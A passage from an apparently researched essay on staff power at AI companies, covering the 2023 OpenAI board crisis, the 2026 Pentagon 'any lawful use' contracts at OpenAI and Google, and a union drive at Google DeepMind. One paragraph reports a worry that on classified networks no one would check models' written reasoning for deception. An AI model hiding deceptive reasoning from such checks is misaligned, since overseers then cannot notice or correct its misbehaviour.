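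The board also talked to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about merging, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and the talks ended almost immediately. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

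Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. The company committed to hiring anyone from OpenAI who wanted to join them.

The staff letter became public on Monday 20 November. Early reports gave 505 signatures, about two-thirds of the staff. By the afternoon there were more than 700, according to an update to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* put the total at 747 by the end of the day. That is 97 per cent of the staff, although the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

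The signers accused the directors of undermining the mission and of never providing "any written evidence" for their allegations. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter's closing paragraphs, in which the signers said they "may choose to resign from OpenAI". They then said more firmly that they would take this step "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They set no deadline, and the word "may" let people support the demands without promising to resign.

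Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal, was now among the signers. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote that morning, in a post quoted in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). The other three directors held out through Monday. Even Shear, their new chief executive, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article in an AI newsletter. The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday, without the signers having to carry out their threat.

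The signers did not get everything they had demanded.

| Demand in the letter | Settlement |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" | Taylor, a software executive, became chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the other seat |
| Reinstate Altman and Brockman | Both got their jobs back but not their board seats; Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 |

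The new board also commissioned an outside review of the dismissal, which OpenAI (2023) announced it had given to the law firm WilmerHale.

### Why the directors gave way

About 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff signed the Maven letter, and the company could have finished the work without them. At OpenAI, Shear would have had about two dozen employees left if everyone who signed had resigned. American labour law does not protect managers such as Murati, who signed first, but the lack of protection hardly mattered because the board could not risk dismissing anyone.

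Yet the number of signatures alone does not seem to have persuaded the directors. Early on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the staff letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits", according to trial exhibits described in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). On Monday night the three remaining directors were still prepared to test whether staff would really leave.

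Microsoft's offer was much harder for the directors to answer. If 700 people had scattered to different employers, OpenAI's work would have slowed down, and a director worried about the pace of AI might have accepted that. Microsoft instead proposed to keep them together under Altman, in a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, suggested at the time that the dismissal might simply move fast-paced commercial work out of OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they would have kept full authority over a company with hardly anyone in it. This account of their reasoning is an inference, since they have publicly explained Altman's dismissal much more fully than his return.

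The offer also removed most of the usual risk of resigning. The dozen or so people who left Google over Maven each had to find another job, whereas OpenAI's staff could all move to Microsoft, whose technology chief, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay. Marc Benioff of Salesforce also asked OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered to match their salaries, but he was recruiting individuals, who would have had to decide one by one.

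Microsoft never had to keep its promise to hire OpenAI's staff. Hiring an entire company would have been expensive and slow, and some employees later told reporters that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft. If so, the resignation threat was partly a bluff. But enough people might still have left to cripple OpenAI, because many were loyal to Altman and the most senior researchers could choose their employer.

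Management was on the signers' side throughout. In passages quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the staff wrote that the leadership team had urged the directors to resign and worked "around the clock" for a settlement. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Together with Altman's text about when to send the letter, this makes the revolt look less spontaneous than the name "staff letter" implies. The employees may well have wanted Altman back without any prompting. But unlike the Maven campaigners, they did not have to organise against their bosses, and nobody risked a manager's displeasure by signing.

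Staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Long-serving employees stood to make millions of dollars, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It is hard to say how many signed for this reason, because loyalty and fear for the company were also reasons to sign. Sutskever said in his deposition that he was not worried about losing his equity when Altman was dismissed. The company's survival left him with a stake worth about $7 billion by May 2026, but that does not prove he was thinking about the money at the time.

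The financial stakes also show a weakness in the board's design. OpenAI withheld equity from its independent directors so that they would not put profit before the mission, but gave it to the employees on whom the directors depended. Investors were exploring legal action that Monday but had no vote to remove the board. Employees, whose wealth depended on the same share price, could put pressure on the board by threatening to resign.

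The last few hundred signatures are probably weaker evidence of conviction than the first few hundred. Staff had spent the weekend posting hearts and the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people" under their own names, so anyone who stayed silent was conspicuous. Some later told reporters that they had felt pressed to sign. The Irish Times reported that colleagues had put growing pressure on Sutskever to change sides. Each new name also made signing safer and abstaining more awkward for everyone else, much as threshold models of collective action predict.

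Toner later suggested that some employees signed out of fear. In an interview described in *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter*, she said they had seen Altman retaliate against critics and "were really afraid of what might happen to them". This may be true of some, but it cannot explain why most of the 505 early signers signed, because Altman had no job at OpenAI at the time and might never have returned.

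A secret ballot would have given better evidence of what employees wanted. In the New York postal strike, only about 22 per cent of the branch's members voted yes, but each did so privately. The 17 days' notice that British law requires would have given OpenAI's directors time to decide how much to disclose, though it was shorter than the 30 days Shear proposed for an independent investigator to report on the dismissal. But delay was risky, because customers were already approaching Anthropic and another developer, Cohere, and rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff. British law would probably not have protected the action anyway, since a dispute over who should run a company is not obviously about the employees' own terms of work.

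### Evidence that staff rescued the company

WilmerHale's review, finished in March 2024, is the strongest support for the view that staff corrected a serious mistake. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, they found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without telling important stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

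Sutskever's testimony makes the process look worse. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He named several people the directors might want to speak to, but he had not interviewed them and did not know of anyone who had. Asked about the process in 2025, he called it "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also misjudged his own colleagues, whom he had not expected "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

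When the staff signed, they knew little about why the board had removed Altman. The board's announcement was vague, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told them in a memo that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" and not malfeasance or anything to do with safety. Shear said on Monday that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A reasonable employee could conclude that four people were wrecking the company for reasons they would not give. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman came back.

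The people who knew the accusations best also came to think that Altman had to return. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, testified that he was "creating chaos" and had at times been deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She nevertheless told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). She has an obvious interest in justifying what she did, but by then she had left to run a competing company and had no need to defend Altman.

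### Evidence that staff removed a restraint

The WilmerHale summary also supports the view that staff overrode the people who were supposed to supervise their employer. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had stated their reasons accurately on 17 November. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review had concluded the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). OpenAI did not publish the full report. The committee that received it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the settlement that reversed the decision they were judging. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

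WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security" or the pace of development. Staff may still have removed a safety check, because the board's oversight of safety depends on the chief executive's honesty. Part-time directors cannot test models themselves, so if the chief executive gives false answers about what the company has tested, the board cannot do its job, whatever its members think about the speed of release.

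Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had for years made the board's work difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the directors learned about on Twitter. Altman appears to have accepted that claim, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a detailed check of her statements. But the example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI treated ChatGPT internally as a low-key research preview and developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022.

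Toner's more serious complaint was that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not know how well those processes were working. She also said he had failed to tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had lied to other directors to get her off the board. Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, she said, but all four directors who dismissed him eventually "couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", as Gizmodo quoted her.

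The litigation produced one example that directly concerns a deployment decision. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, because Sutskever's memo described a similar incident involving it. Schizer told the jury that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming the facts that Musk's lawyers wanted to prove.

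Some of this evidence is shaky. Sutskever heard the Turbo story from Murati, and in 2025 he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also admitted that in 2023 he had only thought he knew Altman's position on reviewing it. Murati said her own concerns about Altman were "completely management related". Altman denied being dishonest. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk's case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

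The accusation also makes the haste that WilmerHale criticised look more understandable. Sutskever sent his memo only to the outside directors, by disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Directors who believe a chief executive manipulates them can hardly give that person weeks of notice. But they could have prepared an explanation for staff, and their failure to do so once the company was in revolt is hard to excuse.

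Murati might have given employees the explanation that the directors did not. She had helped to start the process, but employees who saw her name at the top of the letter had no way of knowing this. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had influenced the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner was explaining the failure of her own plan, so she had reason to shift some of the blame. Still, nearly the whole staff signed the letter, and some might not have if they had known about Murati's role.

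On balance, the directors had a legitimate reason to consider removing Altman, and it was relevant to safety even though they did not object to any particular product. They investigated it poorly and did an even worse job of explaining it. The staff were probably right that the company was in danger, although much of the danger came from their own threat to leave. The staff could not judge whether the accusation was true, and their letter did not ask for an investigation before Altman returned.

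### What followed for oversight

The agreement left OpenAI's board with fewer people from the AI safety field. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors did not seem to have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In a text thread that GeekWire described, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI. Scott's response to Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud during the Maven dispute, was a "strong, strong no". The thread does not prove that Microsoft had a veto, but it shows that Altman helped to vet the people who would supervise him as chief executive.

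In March 2024 the enlarged board adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and created a whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors and a committee on the mission. These changes may have made it easier for directors to learn about problems without relying on Altman. They did not solve the previous board's difficulty, which was making its decision hold after it had learned about problems and acted on them. Several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, including Sutskever, left over the following year.

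Staff power can also support restraint. If the board had dismissed a chief executive for refusing to release a dangerous model, a resignation threat with the same 747 signatures could have protected the public. But those employees would have lacked most of the help that OpenAI's staff received. Microsoft offered everyone a job because it wanted their work to continue. An investor has much less reason to make that offer to people who want to delay a profitable product, and a delay would probably lower the value of the employees' own shares rather than protect it. Their managers might well oppose them too.

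OpenAI's directors kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but after November 2023 any director considering it had to take into account that the staff might leave too.

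## The 2026 Pentagon contracts at Google and OpenAI

In 2023, a large investor backed OpenAI's staff. They next signed a letter in large numbers in February 2026, when they and Google employees opposed the US government, which wanted to use the companies' models with no conditions beyond the law. OpenAI signed a contract and tightened part of it three days later. Google signed a looser one in April, after its staff had spent two months writing letters and lobbying privately.

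### The demand for "any lawful use"

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This language lets the military use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's own policy forbids. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers, but still banned using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new wording, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

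The word "lawful" rules out less than it seems to. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American agencies can legally buy data about people from brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

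Anthropic sued in two courts, which have so far disagreed. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply chain risk designation, made under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

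Lin's ruling stayed in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. That day Morse (2026) predicted from three earlier cases that it would probably agree to a rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

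### The staff letters

While Anthropic's deadline was running, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Any one company could refuse more safely if the others refused too, but the Pentagon was dealing with each of them separately.

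Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the open letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February. The count had passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, by the time of Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It eventually came close to 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. But OpenAI's leaders announced their own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks.

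Staff at Google also tried to work through a single executive. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly supported Anthropic's position. It asked Google to bar its Gemini models from being used for surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported more than 100 signatures, while Turner gave a final count of about 250. Turner later regretted asking for protection only for Americans, because this made a concession before any negotiation had begun.

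On 9 March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the whole industry.

In the last letter, in late April, the signers asked Sundar Pichai to turn down all classified AI work. Turner signed it despite thinking it set the limit in the wrong place. About 600 people had signed when news of the contract broke, and about 1,000 by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously.

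### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes" and listed limits that mostly referred to existing law. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, emphasized practical controls more than these limits. The company would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software, and involve employees with security clearance.

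Critics focused on the wording of the surveillance clause, which barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Data that anyone can buy from a broker is arguably not private. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, at first said the agreement did not permit bulk analysis of such data, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. After a weekend of argument, Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who had signed the 2023 letter, said the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. OpenAI published new terms on 2 March.

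| Subject | As signed on 27 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Expressly covered |
| Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency | Not excluded | The Pentagon affirms that they would need a new agreement |
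| Autonomous weapons | Barred only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

The clause on bought data closed a gap, but the new language still covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and it gives foreigners no protection. It also opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read to mean that the new language adds nothing to those laws. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so other clauses may weaken these protections. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled explanations that week raised more doubts than they settled.

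Staff and customers objected at the same time, so it is hard to say whose objections influenced OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) reported that ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 per cent above the usual rate and that many who left chose Claude, which became the top free app in Apple's American app store. According to OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated summary that may not be exact, a boycott campaign called QuitGPT had more than 1.5 million supporters. But The Decoder notes that Altman's public post about the new clauses was first written for OpenAI's own employees, so he was plainly considering their opinion. In it he admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

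Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's hardware and robotics staff, resigned on the weekend of 7 March, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). OpenAI had published the new contract clauses on the Monday before, so the resignation could not have led Altman to renegotiate, although some accounts, including Nolan's in May, list a senior resignation among the pressures on him. Kalinowski said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". The resignation may have kept the subject in the news, but no one has reported that it led to any further change to the contract.

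The Pentagon also had little reason to resist the amendment. It had told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any, so it gave up only something it said it did not want. It had just cut off Anthropic and needed a replacement. OpenAI's staff and customers got nothing new on autonomous weapons, where the Pentagon did want freedom to act.

### Google's contract

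Google's agreement, first reported on 27 April, lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under its text, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI had at least obtained a contractual guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, while Google had none. He also read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove a technical safeguard if it stops the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so the comparison might make its terms look better than they are.

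Turner also worried about how the model itself would behave. Developers look for signs of deception partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A classified network is cut off from Google's systems, and Turner doubted that the military would have people trained to check that reasoning. He was guessing at the technical arrangements, which are secret, but if he is right, Google has given up one of its better ways of noticing that a model is misbehaving.

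Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. According to the DeepMind researcher, Google never clearly told staff that it was negotiating this contract or had signed it, and many did not know. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

### Turner's bet on a few researchers

Turner had not expected a petition to be enough. His campaign began in January, after Homeland Security officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition about those sales. He considered sit-ins, strikes and a mass resignation, but thought none would work even if he could organise one.

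Turner considered replaceability, meaning how quickly and cheaply an employer can do without the people who stop work or leave. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. But he thought a few people who are very hard to replace drive the teams that build AI models, so ten of them might achieve more than a hundred others. He then decided that one might be enough. Dean had been at Google for 27 years, helped to lead the Gemini project, and had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Pichai would have to listen if Dean threatened to leave over an "any lawful use" contract.

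Turner also thought a small group would be harder to break up. If several senior researchers threatened to leave together, Google could offer some of them a $15 million bonus to stay. Once a few accepted, the rest would no longer know whether anyone else meant it.

The petition was meant to show Dean that colleagues would support him, and several senior employees privately signalled that they would back him if he took a stand. Turner also spent his holiday writing a 25-page proposal, so that Pichai could not settle the matter with a vague promise. It called for Dean to appoint a seven-member body to review sensitive contracts. Executives could overrule the body, but an annual report to all AI staff would have to disclose each time they did. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner gave the cloud division two of the seats and limited any delay to ten days.

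Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the idea of heading the review body, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to two senior policy staff. Members of their team seemed keen but told Turner to expect to wait months. The two senior staff never answered him, and Google signed before the end of April.

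In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. That inference is shaky, since Pichai might have refused Dean too, given what had just happened to Anthropic. But if Turner is right, nobody has yet tested his theory about key researchers, because the plan failed before any of them used their leverage.

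The failure still shows a weakness in the theory. A campaign that depends on one person ends if that person says no, while a campaign that needs 100 signatures can continue after 50 refusals. People in Dean's position also have unusually strong ties to the company and its leaders, and probably little legal protection. The engineers whose departure would hurt Google most may therefore be the least likely to threaten to leave.

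Some evidence supports the other half of Turner's argument, that a few people matter a great deal. On 5 August Google announced that Dean was leaving and that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of DeepMind. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 per cent that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Investors were reacting to both moves, so the fall does not show how much they valued Dean alone.

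### The people who left

Turner left on 9 June without another job lined up. He knew of one other person who had resigned over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security, who said that management had "lost its moral compass". By August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described multiple employees who had publicly given the deal as their reason for quitting. They resigned individually after Google had signed, so Google never faced the prospect of losing them all at once while it could still refuse the contract.

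Present evidence does not support counting Dean among them. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company in which Google is investing. Pichai said they were parting on good terms, and nobody has publicly linked the move to the Pentagon. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reported that DeepMind was also struggling with delayed models and exhausted staff that summer. Turner praised Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that Dean's reasons were unknown.

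Sofia Liguori's reasons for resigning are much clearer. A research engineer in London, she had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. The day after the April deal became public, she stopped work by combining sick leave with holiday, a one-person version of the sick-outs postal workers used in 1969. She resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, which urged colleagues to "stay human" and called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea".

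### The Pentagon's memory of Maven

Protests by Google employees in 2018 may have affected the 2026 negotiations more than anything staff did later. On 18 March The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported in a passage Turner later quoted that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after employees protested. A former official added that the brief supporting Anthropic had revived this concern, and that some in the administration feared Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

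Pentagon officials still saw Google's employees as a risk eight years after the petition, even though Google had deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025 and had courted the Pentagon for years. A customer may doubt an executive's promise after seeing the same company's staff overturn an earlier one. Turner, who had recruited Dean and eight of the 18 DeepMind signers of the brief, believes his campaign added to the Pentagon's caution. The former official's remark supports him, though it is a single anonymous comment.

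Despite the hesitation, Google had its contract within six weeks, so the memory of Maven at most delayed it. That memory may also have made the terms worse. A buyer that expects a supplier to back out has good reason to insist on a contract that gives the supplier no veto and requires it to adjust its safety filters on request. Turner says Google accepted both terms. No source shows that the Pentagon asked for them because of Maven, and it wanted broad rights from every supplier.

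The Washington court's majority accepted that restrictions and an unresolved dispute with a supplier could justify removing that supplier's product. If the full court lets the decision stand, an AI company that looks unreliable because its staff have a record of making it withdraw could lose bids and also have its existing product removed.

### Whether staff should have a veto

There is a serious democratic objection to what the letter writers wanted. Voters choose a government partly to decide how the country defends itself, and they can remove it. Nobody elected the thousand people who wrote to Pichai, and they made up less than 1 per cent of Google's staff. OpenAI appealed to this idea in defending its contract, writing that AI developers needed "deep collaboration" with the democratic process. Altman said around the same time that it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic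 norms because they disliked whoever was in power.

One reply is that an elected government has the right to decide what its army does, but not a right to any particular company's work on any terms it likes. If a supplier declines, officials can buy elsewhere or ask Congress for a law. Congress had decided little in this case. The "any lawful use" rule came from Hegseth's department, and the anonymous DeepMind researcher objected that the country lacked laws to deal with AI surveillance. Staff who asked for a contractual limit were not overruling a vote by Congress. Judge Lin's finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it also makes the appeal to democratic norms awkward, although the Washington court rejected the company's free speech claim.

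These replies are a good defence of refusing, but they do less to justify a standing veto, which staff could use just as easily against work that most of the public supports. Turner seems to have seen this problem, since his proposed rules would have allowed Google to help with missile defence. After his campaign failed, he concluded that society should not depend at all on the consciences of people inside AI companies, and that it needed binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. That position is close to the one held by the defenders of elected government.

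The other familiar objection is that rivals will supply whatever one company refuses. By late April, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms. Turner concedes that xAI would have provided its models whatever Google did, but argues that if Google had shown some independence early on, it might have formed a coalition with Anthropic and OpenAI and made the rest of the industry less timid. That was a reasonable hope in February, but once OpenAI had signed, a refusal by Google would have kept only Gemini out of classified networks. The Pentagon pursued Google despite its doubts, so it presumably either considered the other models imperfect substitutes or wanted more suppliers to strengthen its bargaining position.

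### Why Google yielded in 2018 and not in 2026

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, early March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known staff signatures | More than 4,600 | About 50 of the first 450 on the joint letter | About 600, later about 1,000 |
| What staff objected to | Software for analysing drone video | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |
| Government penalty for refusing | None known | Threatened against Anthropic, then imposed | In force against Anthropic |
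| Public reaction | Months of bad press | Bad press and a mass boycott | Much less attention |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms | No reported change |

The biggest difference between 2018 and 2026 is the punishment of Anthropic. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon. In 2026 it could see what might happen if it refused, because Hegseth had at first claimed that every military contractor must stop using Claude for any purpose. He later backed down, but Google sells cloud services to thousands of businesses and could hardly ignore the threat. It was also fighting antitrust cases, which gave it another reason to avoid a quarrel with the administration.

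The threat of government punishment probably explains why neither company refused outright, but OpenAI faced the same government as Google and still reopened its contract. The difference in publicity probably explains why only OpenAI improved its terms. OpenAI had about 50 known signers at the time, far fewer than Google, but its customers could quickly switch to Claude. Google signed after most of the public anger had been directed at OpenAI. Google's deal attracted less debate even inside the company, and the DeepMind researcher suspected that executives were hoping people had moved on.

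Google's own staff were also in a weaker position than in 2018, with fewer internal channels and less secure jobs. The Maven campaigners spent three months arguing openly about a contract that was coming up for renewal, but many of their successors never learned that one was under negotiation.

They also had a less concrete target for their objections. Analysing drone video for the military was easy for anyone to understand and for reporters to write about. An "any lawful use" contract does not specify a use, and Google's employees will not find out what the Pentagon does with Gemini on a classified network. Google did stop bidding for one drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, which suggests that objections to a specific weapon can still succeed there.

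## The union route at Google DeepMind

While Alex Turner was trying to win over individual executives, some colleagues in London were joining the Communication Workers Union (CWU) because they wanted Google to negotiate with DeepMind staff collectively. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. By December 2026 they were expecting a vote on whether the union could bargain for them. If they win the vote, DeepMind will have the first recognised union at a leading AI developer.

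Unlike earlier protests at Google, a recognised union would have an official who can negotiate and a way to measure support. But British law would oblige Google to bargain with it only over pay, hours and holidays, and the organisers' main complaint is about military contracts.

### From a members' vote to the arbitration committee

In the campaign's first formal step, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to request recognition. The union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates the vote to May, while Novara Media's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* dates it to April. The union published the percentage but not the number of people who voted.

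On 5 May 2026, eight days after the Pentagon deal became public, the CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to Google asking for joint recognition. They gave the company ten working days to agree or to accept mediated talks. Several news outlets ran headlines saying that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The correction was fair, because nobody had yet asked staff outside the CWU.

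Google rejected the staff's move to unionise on 19 May, the last of the ten working days, but offered to meet the unions through the conciliation service Acas. The CWU welcomed the offer as a historic first, while a company spokesperson called it "a standard next step", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

The meetings that followed produced no agreement. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, says staff came away thinking Google was not taking their demands seriously. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that senior managers had stayed away and sent human resources staff, who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

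On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides whether an employer must recognise a union. The same day, the organisers emailed all of DeepMind's UK staff, asking them to vote in the ballot they hoped would follow. They wrote that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

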